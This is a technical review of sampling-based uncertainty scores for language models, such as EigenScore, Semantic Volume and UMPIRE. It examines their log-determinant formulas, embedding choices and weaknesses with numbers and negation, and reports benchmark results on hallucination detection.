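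In the two-painter example, suppose the first answer was "Rembrandt", and its similarity is 0.9 to a second "Rembrandt" and 0.1 to "Vermeer". Let λ be 2, a large value that makes the effect visible in a single token. Steering then lowers the probability of "Rembrandt" from 0.8 to about 0.45 and raises that of "Vermeer" from 0.2 to about 0.55.

Without correction, the steered sample would exaggerate the model's doubt. Importance weighting corrects this by giving each answer a weight of p/q. A steered "Rembrandt" counts as 0.8/0.45, or about 1.78 answers, and a steered "Vermeer" as 0.2/0.55, or about 0.36. On average, the weighted shares return to 0.8 and 0.2, but the minority answer appears much sooner than it would without steering.

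Park and Cho tested semantic entropy on 15 combinations of model and dataset, with 16 answers per question. Steering gave a higher AUROC than ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 in all 15, with gains of 0.01 to 0.16 and an average of 0.08. Some of the smaller gains are well within the variation between subsamples of 200 questions. Because the number of answers stayed at 16, the comparison doesn't show how many fewer samples steering would need to match the score of ordinary sampling.

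Steering also has drawbacks. Ordinary sampling can produce all the answers in parallel, but steered answers must be generated one after another, with many extra similarity checks. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size. It stayed above 40% of the nominal size, so 16 steered answers were equivalent to at least six or seven unweighted ones. Some of the new variety also comes from nonsense. In the Hubble example, steering found one new method, based on the cosmic microwave background, but four of the eight answers were meaningless, including "Find the word answer (WA). I think. Haha".

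The weights are supposed to make such nonsense nearly harmless, because the model gives it very little probability. This works for semantic entropy, which adds up the weights within each group, but it wouldn't work for a plain log-determinant. Like quality in a DPP, the weights would only multiply the determinant by the same factor whether the low-weight answer repeats the others or contradicts them. The nonsense would keep its full effect on the angles. Park and Cho didn't test a determinant, and combining the two ideas would require a different correction.

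### Using a DPP to write varied answers

A DPP can also select the answers, as in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*. The method draws candidates independently, weights them to correct for the sampling temperature, and then uses the DPP to pick K of them. On grade-school mathematics problems, this gave more varied solutions, and the chance that at least one of the K was correct changed by no more than 0.01.

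The diversity of the selected answers reveals very little about the model's uncertainty. Suppose a pool of 100 answers contains "Rembrandt" 95 times and five other painters once each. Two identical strings make the determinant zero, so a DPP that picks three answers can include "Rembrandt" only once. At least two of the three will name other painters, although the model gave Rembrandt about 95% of its probability. If the vectors for different painters are at right angles, the three selected answers have a determinant of 1, the same as for a model that had no idea which painter was right.

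The pool's members are independent draws, so a system could compute its uncertainty score on the pool and show the user the varied selection.

### Which vector represents an answer

Each layer of a language model produces a hidden state for every token. A token's hidden state can carry information from all the tokens before it, so the last token's hidden state can represent the whole answer.

EigenScore and UMPIRE both use the model's hidden states to turn each answer into a vector, but the evidence on which layer works best conflicts. Chen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B on conversational questions and found that layers near the middle did clearly better than early or final ones, and that the last token did better than an average over all the tokens. Lau and colleagues tried different layers on 3,000 image questions and found only slight differences in AUROC. They chose the last layer because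 it did best.

The choice of token may explain part of this. The final layer's vector is used directly to predict the next token, so at an ordinary word it may reflect the next word more than the answer's meaning. UMPIRE takes its vector from the special token that marks the end of the answer. This explanation is only a guess, since the two experiments also used different models and different kinds of question. The choice of layer is worth checking again for any new model.

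Semantic Volume instead requires choosing an embedding model. Li and colleagues used one with 1.5 billion parameters that produces 1,536 numbers per text, then reduced these to fewer dimensions. Larger embedding models helped little. In the experiments in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*, a small embedding model and a larger one performed about equally on open-ended text, but the larger one better distinguished between mathematical solutions. The generating model's own hidden states often worked as well as the small embedding model, but were not consistently better.

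The choice of embedding may matter less for U than one would expect, at least for short answers about images. Lau and colleagues took answers from one image model, LLaVA-v1.5-13b, and computed U from the hidden states of six other models. The AUROC stayed between 0.859 and 0.863, compared with 0.863 for LLaVA's own vectors. The similar results could also mean that these models share the same weaknesses.

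### Names, numbers and negations

Lau and colleagues describe two questions where the sampled answers' embeddings were spread very differently. In the first, the model misread a "No Littering" sign and confidently answered "Parking". Its sampled answers included "Traffic", "Dump" and "Truck", whose vectors were far apart, so U was high. The second was a counting question that the model got wrong. Its sampled answers included "6", "7" and "8", which contradict one another just as much, but their vectors were close together, so U was low. UMPIRE still flagged this question because, unlike EigenScore and Semantic Volume, it has a probability term, and the model had given each digit a low probability.

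A larger test suggests that embedding models generally handle numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the correct answer's vector was closer to the question's 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Embedding models built on large language models reached 56%, and older types 51%. Decimals such as 0.8 were the easiest format at 62%, while four-digit whole numbers were at chance.

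This is indirect evidence, because two answers could be far apart and still equally close to the question. But it suggests that embeddings represent numerical values poorly, which is worrying for questions about quantities and perhaps dates.

Negation is worse, because an embedding model can place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Of nine embedding models, eight placed the negation closer than the paraphrase and one placed them equally close. For one of the eight, the cosine was 0.82 with the paraphrase and 0.94 with the negation. The determinant for two answers with cosine ρ is 1 − ρ², which is 0.33 for the paraphrase and 0.12 for the negation. A log-determinant score would therefore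 rate the paraphrase pair as more uncertain than the contradictory pair.

That example is worse than average. For sentence pairs that people rated as nearly equivalent, Cao found the paraphrase closer than the negation in 77% of cases. For pairs rated as roughly similar, the paraphrase was closer about half the time. Cao also proposes giving more weight to the entries of the vector that best separate negations from paraphrases. This improved the handling of negation without retraining the embedding model, and it is worth trying in an uncertainty score.

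Longer answers make such differences harder to detect. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared negated sentences with lightly altered ones and found that the two were less clearly separated when the sentences were longer. In an extreme example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence of more than 40 words had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a version that added "very well". Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

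Most of this evidence comes from full sentences, with much less from bare answers of one or two words. Asking the model for a bare answer should help with names, because it removes the shared wording that makes the vectors of contradictory sentences more similar. It probably won't help with digits, as the counting question shows.

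## Scores built on the determinant alone: EigenScore and Semantic Volume

EigenScore, published in 2024, introduced the log-determinant to score a model's sampled answers. Semantic Volume, published in 2025, used a separate embedding model to produce the vectors that represent the answers. Neither method uses the probabilities the model gave its answers, so both scores depend only on how the vectors are arranged.

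### The EigenScore formula

Chen and colleagues sample K = 10 answers at a temperature of 0.5 and define the score as

E = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI)

where Σ is a K by K matrix built from the answers' hidden states and α = 0.001 is the jitter. Apart from a factor of two, this has the same form as the volume term of UMPIRE.

They call Σ a covariance matrix. To compute a covariance, one normally subtracts the average answer vector from every answer vector, which leaves only the differences between answers. The EigenScore formula instead subtracts from each vector the mean of its own entries. For example, (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) has a mean of 0.4 and becomes (0.5, −0.3, −0.2). If the positive and negative entries of each vector roughly cancel, subtracting the near-zero mean changes little, so Σ is close to a plain similarity matrix. In an appendix, Lau and colleagues instead describe Σ as a d by d matrix,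 where d is the number of entries in each vector.

Worked examples from Chen and colleagues support the K by K reading. When LLaMA-7B gave the same answer ten times, the matrix had one eigenvalue of 5.24 and nine of 0.001. Subtracting the average answer would have turned all ten vectors into zeros and left ten eigenvalues of 0.001.

The eigenvalue of 5.24 also means that the vectors don't have length 1, because ten identical unit vectors would give an eigenvalue of 10. Length therefore affects the score a little. Two sets of ten identical answers scored −2.63 and −2.67, although neither had any diversity.

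Other researchers don't always compute EigenScore the way Chen and colleagues did. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, keeps α at 0.001 but by default averages the last layer's hidden states over all tokens. Chen and colleagues had found that this worked worse than using the last token's hidden state from a middle layer. If EigenScore performs poorly in a later benchmark, such choices may be part of the reason.

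### What the score responds to

The examples come from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The printed scores use base-10 logarithms, so each eigenvalue at the minimum of 0.001 contributes −3 before division by ten and adds −0.3 to the score. Chen and colleagues treated scores above −1.74 as a sign of error.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Distinct strings | EigenScore | Model's main answer |
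|---|---|---|---|---|
| What were the princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor called? | "electors" every time | 1 | −2.63 | right |
| Who won the most Stanley Cups? | "the detroit red wings" every time | 1 | −2.63 | wrong |
| Who said "have you no sense of decency"? | Welch five times, McCarthy four times, Stalin once | 5 | −1.85 | right |
| Who said "I will not go quietly into the night"? | Five different people | 6 | −1.61 | wrong |
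| When did Mass in Latin stop? | 1969 nine times in five wordings, 1965 once | 6 | −1.59 | wrong |

The first two rows show the problem of repeated errors in real data, because a correct answer and a wrong one get the same score. In the last row, nine of the ten answers agree on 1969, yet the set scores slightly higher than a set that names five different people. The threshold correctly flags the question, but mostly because the model varied its wording.

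In nearly all of the printed examples, the number of eigenvalues above the floor equals the number of distinct strings. Even "robert f. kennedy" and "robert f kennedy" count as two, although the full stop adds an eigenvalue of only about 0.005. The weakness in the invented painter example therefore also occurs with real hidden states. The larger jitter reduces this weakness. An eigenvalue of 0.005 contributes −2.3, compared with −3 at the floor, so a trivial change of wording raises the score much less than a new name does.

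### The original tests of EigenScore

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, open models that are now several generations old. They used four datasets. The model answers from a supplied passage in CoQA and SQuAD, and from memory in Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

They compared EigenScore with three simpler signals. Perplexity here is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a single answer. Length-normalised entropy averages the same quantity over the ten sampled answers. Lexical similarity is the average ROUGE-L overlap between pairs of sampled answers, with low overlap treated as a sign of error. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-7B, where an answer counts as correct if its embedding has a cosine above 0.9 with that of the reference:

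| Dataset | Perplexity | Length-normalised entropy | Lexical similarity | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.641 | 0.687 | 0.748 | 0.804 |
| SQuAD | 0.575 | 0.701 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
| Natural Questions | 0.740 | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.765 |
| TriviaQA | 0.836 | 0.834 | 0.826 | 0.827 |

EigenScore was clearly best on the two datasets with passages and slightly ahead on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, perplexity did best for all three models under this marking rule. Chen and colleagues attribute this to TriviaQA's short answers, usually one or two words, for which an average of token probabilities works well. EigenScore's extra sampling brought no benefit on this dataset over perplexity, which needs only one answer.

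EigenScore's lead depends on how strictly researchers mark answers. On CoQA with LLaMA-7B, its lead over lexical similarity was only 0.006 when a ROUGE-L of 0.3 counted as correct, but 0.030 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.042 at 0.7. ROUGE may also make scores of this kind look better than they are. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that effective rank, a related measure of how evenly the eigenvalues are spread, looked promising under ROUGE but didn't consistently track errors under measures closer to human judgement.

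The comparison with semantic entropy is weaker evidence because Chen and colleagues copied the semantic entropy figures from another paper instead of running both methods on the same answers. On CoQA with LLaMA-7B, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.757 against 0.682 for semantic entropy, with answers marked by ROUGE-L. Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues later compared the two methods, mostly on image tasks, in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025), and EigenScore did worse on average.

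Sampling ten answers was a reasonable choice. On Natural Questions, the AUROC rose until about 15 answers and then levelled off. Calculating the score and clipping the activations took only about 0.06 seconds per question.

### Clipping extreme activations

Chen and colleagues also tried to make repeated errors detectable. They noticed that the next-to-last layer of LLaMA-7B often produces extreme values and suspected that these push the model towards giving the same answer every time. Among four example questions, the two with repeated wrong answers averaged 13 and 15 extreme values, while the two with varied wrong answers averaged 2 and 3.

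Their remedy, feature clipping, caps these values while the model is generating:

1. Keep a running store of 3,000 recent token vectors from that layer.
2. For each position in the vector, find the limits that cut off the highest 0.2% and the lowest 0.2% of stored values.
3. Replace any new value beyond a limit with the limit itself.

Clipping changes both the sampled answers and their vectors. Without clipping, the model answered "Freddie Mercury" in all ten samples when asked who sang on "The Great Gig in the Sky". With clipping, one sample named the correct singer, Clare Torry. The score rose from −2.63 to −2.38, still far below the threshold, so the method missed the error.

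Another example counts as a success, but only because of a bad reference answer. When asked "who are you in assassin's creed 4", the model answered "Edward Kenway" ten times. With clipping, it also named Connor, Ezio and Alexander Hamilton, and the score rose above the threshold. The dataset's reference answer is "third-person perspective", so the original answer counted as wrong. But Edward Kenway is the game's main character, so clipping made a correct answer look uncertain.

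On average, clipping helped slightly, raising EigenScore's AUROC by 0.006 to 0.012 in four tests. It helped lexical similarity more in all four, with gains of 0.009 to 0.018. The main results used clipping only for EigenScore. Applying it to lexical similarity as well shrinks EigenScore's lead over that method for LLaMA-7B from 0.056 to 0.038 on CoQA and from 0.027 to 0.017 on Natural Questions.

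The clipping limits also need data from many questions. When Chen and colleagues set them from the current question alone, EigenScore did worse than with no clipping.

### Semantic Volume and its projection

For Semantic Volume, Li and colleagues sample n = 20 answers at a temperature of 1, embed them with a separate model and scale each vector to length 1. They then project the vectors from 1,536 dimensions down to 20, using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The score is

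log det(ṼᵀṼ + εI)

where the columns of Ṽ are the projected vectors and ε = 10⁻¹⁰. They choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on 100 labelled examples. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are real errors) and recall (the share of real errors that the method flags).

The same formula can detect ambiguous questions. In that case, the 20 vectors represent rewordings of the question, and the projection keeps only ten dimensions. The matrix then has rank at most ten, so at least ten of its 20 eigenvalues are zero. Without jitter, the determinant would be zero for every question.

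With jitter, each of those ten zero eigenvalues contributes log(10⁻¹⁰) = −23.03, so together they contribute −230.3. This doesn't affect the ranking, because every question gets the same −230.3. If the other ten eigenvalues contribute −12 for one question and −30 for another, the scores are −242.3 and −260.3, and the gap is still 18. A threshold tuned on labelled examples also shifts by −230.3.

Besides shifting the scores, the projection makes them less sensitive to slight differences in wording. Without it, the ten smallest eigenvalues, which influence the score most, would each contribute their own logarithm. The projection replaces these contributions with a constant. This may be why Li and colleagues found that projecting improved F1, although Semantic Volume beat several of the other methods without it.

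### Repeated answers and a tiny jitter

Repeated answers also produce eigenvalues of zero, but the number of zeros varies from question to question, so they do change the ranking. Suppose all 20 sampled answers are "Ireland". The matrix has one eigenvalue of 20 and 19 zeros, and the score is −434.5. If one of the answers is "Republic of Ireland" instead, with a cosine of 0.95 to the others, the score rises to −413.8. If that answer names a different country, and its vector is at a right angle to the others, the score is −411.5. The rewording therefore raises the score by 20.6, almost as much as the contradiction, which raises it by 23.0.

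The choice of ε can affect the score itself, because the smallest eigenvalues dominate the logarithm of the determinant. Li and colleagues argue that ε affects only numerical stability, but they compare it with the spectral norm, which is the largest eigenvalue. Exact repeats are also common among short factual answers, though they may well be rare among reworded questions, which are long sentences. Li and colleagues say that repeats are rare in practice, but their own examples of low-scoring answers are "Spain" five times, "Italy" five times, and "Ireland" four times with one "Republic of Ireland".

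### The original tests of Semantic Volume

The main test used 5,000 TriviaQA questions answered by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. Li and colleagues selected 2,500 right answers and 2,500 wrong ones, using a ROUGE-L score of 0.3 as the cut-off. They later checked 1,000 of these labels by hand and agreed with 95.1% of them, which is more checking than most work in this field includes.

| AUROC | Semantic Volume | Semantic entropy | Lexical similarity |
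|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.797 | 0.739 | 0.733 |
| SQuAD, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.688 | 0.649 | 0.624 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.732 | 0.787 |

For the small model, Semantic Volume clearly outperforms the other methods on both datasets. Results varied far less across three repeated runs than between methods. For the larger model, it still beats semantic entropy by a wide margin but is only 0.01 ahead of lexical similarity, which counts overlapping words. EigenScore also did no better than lexical similarity on TriviaQA. When answers are only a word or two long, word overlap captures most of the disagreement an embedding can represent.

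### Detecting ambiguous questions

Li and colleagues tested questions for ambiguity by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reword each one 20 times, adding specific context each time. An ambiguous question should produce rewordings with different meanings. "What is the cure for Cured?" produced questions about a fictional disease, a genetic disorder, a film and a video game, while "Who plays harry in the amazing spider man 2?" produced nearly identical ones. The spread of the rewordings depends on the model that writes them, which can be different from the model that answers the question.

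On CLAMBER, a benchmark of about 3,000 questions, half of them ambiguous, Semantic Volume had an accuracy of 58.0% and an F1 of 69.1%. Both were the highest of the methods tested, but labelling every question as ambiguous would give an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%. Semantic Volume's scores imply that it flagged about 94% of the ambiguous questions but also about 78% of the clear ones. An assistant that used it to decide when to ask for clarification would therefore ask about most clear questions too.

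ChatGPT, when prompted to reason step by step about whether each question was ambiguous, had almost the same accuracy, 57.3%. Its F1 was lower, at 56.9%, which implies that it flagged about 56% of the ambiguous questions and 42% of the clear ones. Part of the difference in F1 comes from the score's threshold, which Li and colleagues chose to maximise F1. On a balanced set, this favours flagging nearly everything when the score separates the two groups poorly. Results on a second dataset, AmbigQA, were similar (55.7% accuracy and 67.6% F1).

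One of their examples suggests that the false alarms come from context added in the rewordings. CLAMBER labels "What do you call a ten sided shape?" as ambiguous because the shape could be flat or solid. Semantic Volume gave it a high score, but all five printed rewordings ask about a flat shape. They differ mainly in the added context, such as a British coin, a geometry lesson and a Chinese pagoda. Rewordings of a clear question could add equally varied context and give it a high score too.

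### Is the log-determinant an entropy?

Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues offer the same theoretical justification. If the answers' vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, the log-determinant of the covariance matrix gives their differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a continuous distribution is. For a Gaussian in d dimensions with covariance matrix Σ, the formula is

h = ½ log det Σ + (d/2)(1 + log 2π)

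In one dimension, the entropy is log σ + 1.42, where σ is the standard deviation, so doubling σ adds 0.69. With more dimensions, the determinant combines the spread in every direction. The second term is the same for all questions, so ranking them by log det Σ gives the same order as ranking them by entropy.

The formula is correct, but it needs the covariance matrix of the whole distribution, which the scores estimate from only ten or twenty answers. Twenty vectors vary in at most 19 directions around their average, so in a space of 1,536 dimensions the determinant of their estimated covariance matrix is zero and the estimated entropy is minus infinity. *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix* (Cai, Liang and Zhou, 2013) proved that no better estimator can fix this. The error vanishes only if the number of samples becomes much larger than the number of dimensions. When there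 are more dimensions than samples, reliable estimation is impossible even if the spread is known to be equal in every direction.

Projection helps here. With 20 rewordings in ten dimensions, their result means that any estimator of the log-determinant has a worst-case mean squared error of at least 1.05, or a typical error of about 1. That would be tolerable if scores differed much more than this between questions. With 20 answers in 20 dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix is still singular. Li and colleagues' proof also inverts a matrix that has an inverse only if there are at least as many linearly independent answers as dimensions. In the main experiment, a single repeated answer breaks this condition.

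A score can be useful without estimating entropy accurately, because it only has to rank questions. If the vectors were Gaussian and there were more samples than dimensions, the estimate's bias would be the same for every question and wouldn't change the ranking. The harder problem is that sampled answers may not be Gaussian.

A Gaussian is a single cloud that thins out from its centre, but answers to factual questions tend to form separate clusters. Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues consider an ideal embedding in which answers with the same meaning have a cosine of 1 and all others a cosine of 0. They prove that each nonzero eigenvalue then equals the number of answers sharing one meaning, as in the invented painter example. This interpretation of the eigenvalues does not assume a Gaussian.

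A tiny jitter makes Semantic Volume insensitive to the sizes of the clusters, which also casts doubt on Li and colleagues' claim that semantic entropy is a special case of Semantic Volume. With ideal clusters, a 19–1 split between two painters has a semantic entropy of 0.20 and a 10–10 split has 0.69, but their Semantic Volumes are nearly equal, at −411.5 and −409.9.

Li and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption. For each set of vectors, they measured each vector's distance from the mean, adjusted for the covariance, and compared these distances with those expected from a Gaussian. They counted a set as close to Gaussian if the fit had an R² above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. About 90% of the sets of reworded questions met this threshold, but only 71% of the sets of answers did. They present the theory as an aid to interpretation and acknowledge that the fit is imperfect.

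A Gaussian is continuous, so it has zero probability of producing the same vector twice. When answers repeat exactly, the Gaussian assumption fails, and the supposed entropy depends largely on the choice of jitter.

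## What the tests of UMPIRE found

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume*, Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026) tested UMPIRE mostly on questions about images, with smaller tests on audio and video. The score is V = U + αQ, where U is the log-determinant term, Q is the average of one minus the model's probability for each sampled answer, and α is the weight of Q. In most tests they set α without labels, so that U and αQ had about the same typical size.

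UMPIRE did better than the methods it was compared with, but most of its ability to rank answers comes from Q. The determinant helps mainly with calibration.

### The main comparison

| Input | Model | Question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Images | LLaVA-1.5-13B | VQAv2 (15,000 questions), AdVQA (10,000), OKVQA (5,000), MathVista (1,000), VQA-RAD (450) |
| Audio | Phi-4-multimodal | SLUE-P2-SQA5, Spoken SQuAD |
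| Video | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | Video-MME (short videos) |

VQAv2 is a general set of questions about images. AdVQA has adversarial questions, OKVQA has questions that require knowledge from outside the image, MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about images, and VQA-RAD covers radiology scans.

For each question, Lau and colleagues sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, using a prompt that asked for a word or a phrase. They judged the correctness of a separate low-temperature answer by exact match. On 3,000 VQAv2 questions, they also judged correctness with ROUGE-L and with GPT-4o, and UMPIRE still had the highest AUROC.

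The tests mainly compared UMPIRE with EigenScore, semantic entropy and length-normalised entropy. The UMPIRE paper lowered EigenScore's jitter from 0.001 to 10⁻⁸ because EigenScore then performed better, which makes the comparison fairer. The improvement is a little surprising, since a tiny jitter makes the score depend mostly on the number of distinct strings. But answers of one or two words can't be reworded in many ways, so counting distinct strings may work reasonably well here.

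These are the averages over all eight question sets:

| | UMPIRE | EigenScore | Semantic entropy | Length-normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.818 | 0.807 | 0.787 | 0.716 |
| Correlation with error rate | 0.889 | 0.789 | 0.687 | 0.736 |
| Calibration error | 0.075 | 0.232 | 0.214 | 0.095 |
| AURAC (selective answering) | 0.654 | 0.642 | 0.622 | 0.609 |

UMPIRE's AUROC is consistently higher than EigenScore's, but by at most 0.019 on any question set. The average lead is 0.011, which means that UMPIRE puts about 11 more pairs in every 1,000 in the right order. Its lead over length-normalised entropy is much larger.

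UMPIRE's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Lau and colleagues compared the methods on nine combinations of three image models and three question sets. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on AUROC gave a p-value of 0.002 against each of the three rivals. This is the lowest value possible with nine pairs, and it means UMPIRE had a higher AUROC than each rival in all nine combinations.

UMPIRE misses many errors when false alarms have to be rare. With a threshold that flags 10% of the right answers, it catches 51% of the wrong ones on average, compared with 49% for EigenScore. With a threshold that flags only 1% of the right answers, it catches 20%, compared with 17% for EigenScore.

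### Does the error rate rise in step with the score?

The second row of the table shows how close the relationship between score and error rate is to a straight line. To compute this, Lau and colleagues sort the questions by score and divide them into 50 equal-sized bins. They then calculate the Pearson correlation across bins between the highest score in each bin and its share of wrong answers.

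Suppose three bins have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If their error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%, the correlation is 1. If the error rates are 5%, 10% and 60%, the correlation falls to 0.90, although the error rate still rises with the score. The uneven steps in the second case would not lower the AUROC.

A score that rises in a straight line with the probability of a wrong answer is easy to convert into that probability without labels. Lau and colleagues took an unlabelled 5% of each question set, mapped the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, and computed the calibration error of the result. This rescaling works only if the sample includes questions the model almost always gets right and others it almost always gets wrong. A single outlier in the sample can also shift every estimate.

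EigenScore's calibration error of 0.232 is therefore partly due to this rescaling, which suits it poorly. Length-normalised entropy was the worst of the four at ranking, but its calibration error of 0.095 was close to UMPIRE's, and it was better calibrated than UMPIRE on OKVQA and Video-MME.

### What the determinant adds

In the most informative experiment, Lau and colleagues scored the same questions with U alone, with Q alone and with both. For the last column, they tuned α on a labelled 10% of the data.

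| Average over eight sets | U alone | Q alone | Both, no labels | Both, tuned with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.797 | 0.813 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Correlation with error rate | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.904 | 0.917 |
| Calibration error | 0.230 | 0.071 | 0.062 | 0.048 |

On average, the determinant does not improve ranking. Without labels, Q alone has a higher AUROC than the full score on five sets, the same on AdVQA, and a lower one on VQA-RAD and Video-MME, with all differences below 0.01. A user who only wants to know which answers to check first could skip the embeddings. Q needs only the probabilities of the sampled answers, so it would also work with a service that returns token probabilities but not hidden states.

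The determinant does make the relationship with the error rate straighter, raising the average correlation from 0.844 to 0.904. Its effect on calibration is less consistent. Lau and colleagues report that adding U cuts the calibration error by more than 30%, but that figure uses the tuned α. Without labels, the cut is from 0.071 to 0.062, or about 13%. Q alone is better calibrated than the untuned full score on three of the eight sets:

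| Calibration error | Q alone | Both, no labels | Both, tuned with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 0.029 | 0.089 | 0.083 |
| VQA-RAD | 0.045 | 0.072 | 0.061 |
| Video-MME | 0.071 | 0.126 | 0.055 |

The full score has an average AUROC of 0.812 in this experiment but 0.818 in the main comparison. The largest discrepancy is on the audio set SLUE, where UMPIRE scores 0.822 here and 0.895 there. Repeated runs differ by only about 0.003, so chance can't explain that gap. If 0.822 is correct, UMPIRE's average in the main comparison falls to 0.809, barely above EigenScore's 0.807. EigenScore's average might fall too, because U alone scores only 0.789 on SLUE in this experiment. Comparisons within either table are safer than comparisons between the two tables.

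Lau and colleagues also used likelihood-ratio tests to check whether U carries information that Q lacks. They fitted one logistic regression that predicts correctness from Q and another that predicts it from Q and U, then measured how much better the second fits. If U added nothing, the test statistic would average about 1. The statistic was between 31 and 526 on the five image sets, with p-values below 0.0001.

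So U does add something, but the statistic is a poor measure of how much, because it grows with the number of questions. If the regressions used every question in each set, adding U multiplied the typical probability given to the true outcome by only 1.004 on OKVQA and 1.035 on VQA-RAD. The tests also don't show that U improves the ranking. Logistic regression assumes an S-shaped curve between Q and the error rate, and U may help only by correcting the shape of that curve. This would fit the other results, in which U improves the correlation but doesn't change AUROC.

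### Calibration with labels

When some labelled questions are available, Platt scaling is a better way to get probabilities. It fits an S-shaped curve that converts a score into a probability of error. Lau and colleagues fitted the curve on 20% of each image set and measured the calibration error on the rest, averaging over ten random splits.

| Method | Calibration error after Platt scaling |
|---|---|
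| UMPIRE | 0.029 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.036 |
| Q alone | 0.038 |
| EigenScore | 0.049 |
| U alone | 0.050 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.052 |

Using labels removes most of the differences in calibration error between methods. On the image sets, EigenScore's error falls from about 0.22 to 0.049, and semantic entropy's falls from 0.194 to 0.036. UMPIRE still has the lowest average error, but it is only 0.007 below semantic entropy, which does better on MathVista.

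The results with labels are also the best evidence for keeping the determinant. With labels, the full score is at least as well calibrated as Q alone on all five image sets, including the two where Q alone had been better. The gain is largest on AdVQA, where the calibration error falls from 0.034 to 0.012.

### An error that Q catches and one that U catches

The terms can complement each other, as in the counting question and the "No Littering" sign described earlier. U missed the counting error because the digits' vectors were close together, but Q detected it. When the model misread the sign, it gave "Parking" a high probability, so only U detected the error.

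Contradictory answers other than digits can also have similar hidden states. Hoche and colleagues compared the hidden states of contradictory answers with the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital." and "Madrid is the capital.", and found an average cosine of 0.87. They attribute this similarity to the shared ending. Bare digits have no shared ending, so their similarity may have a different cause, but U would underestimate the disagreement in both cases.

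The sign example deserves more caution. Its low Q means one answer has most of the probability, so the scattered answers, such as "Dump" and "Truck", must be rare among the 50 samples. A few such outliers can raise U considerably, even when the main answer is right. Adding U leaves the average AUROC unchanged, so the errors it helps detect must be roughly balanced by right answers that it makes look doubtful.

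### How many samples are worth paying for

Most of the benefit comes from the first few answers. Lau and colleagues measured the AUROC on VQAv2 and the total time per question on a single L40 graphics card, including the time to generate the answers:

| Sampled answers | AUROC | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.849 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.861 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.867 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.872 | 1.84 |
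| 20 | 0.873 | 3.48 |
| 50 | 0.876 | 8.38 |

Using 50 answers instead of 5 takes eight times as long and raises the AUROC by only 0.009. Five is a sensible default for short answers about images, although the main results all use 50.

Nearly all of this time goes to generating and embedding the answers. Calculating UMPIRE itself takes less than a thousandth of a second, whereas semantic entropy takes about 9 seconds per question because it uses another model to compare the answers in pairs. The time for semantic entropy depends heavily on the number of answers and the setup. With 20 answers, Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues measured only 0.72 seconds on OKVQA.

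Lau and colleagues also compared UMPIRE with methods that need only one answer. On VQAv2, using that answer's probability gave an AUROC of 0.633 and took 0.23 seconds. Asking the model to state its confidence did worse still, at 0.572.

The gap between 0.633 and 0.849 is suspiciously large. If the most likely answer has probability p, the expected value of Q lies between 1 − p and 1 − p². That range is 0.10 to 0.19 for p = 0.9 and 0.50 to 0.75 for p = 0.5, so the probability of the most likely answer should contain much of the information in Q. In Chen and colleagues' tests, perplexity computed from a single answer reached 0.836 on TriviaQA, where answers are also very short.

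The temperature may explain this. The single answer came from sampling at 0.01, and if the software also computed that answer's probability at that temperature, almost every probability would be close to 1, even where the model was split 60–40 between two answers. This is only a guess, but someone should rule it out before treating these figures as evidence that extra samples are worth the extra computation.

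### Long reasoning and generated media

Long answers can make Q practically the same for every question. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, an answer of 1,740 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁰, and one minus that is practically 1.

Length normalisation corrects this by replacing the probability p of an N-token answer with p^(1/N), which gives 0.9 again in this example. Q then measures roughly how unsure the model was about each token, and no longer estimates the chance that two sampled answers differ.

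Lau and colleagues tested this version with Qwen3-VL-8B in its reasoning mode, whose answers averaged 1,740 tokens:

| AUROC | UMPIRE | EigenScore | Semantic entropy | Length-normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 0.745 | 0.724 | 0.719 | 0.702 |
| MMMU, computer science | 0.740 | 0.725 | 0.659 | 0.665 |

UMPIRE again scores highest, 0.021 and 0.015 above EigenScore. This is encouraging, but it covers only one model and two sets of questions. The results also don't separate U from Q, so they don't show whether the determinant matters more here, where the probabilities of whole answers are less informative. On short answers, length normalisation made little difference to AUROC and had no consistent effect on calibration.

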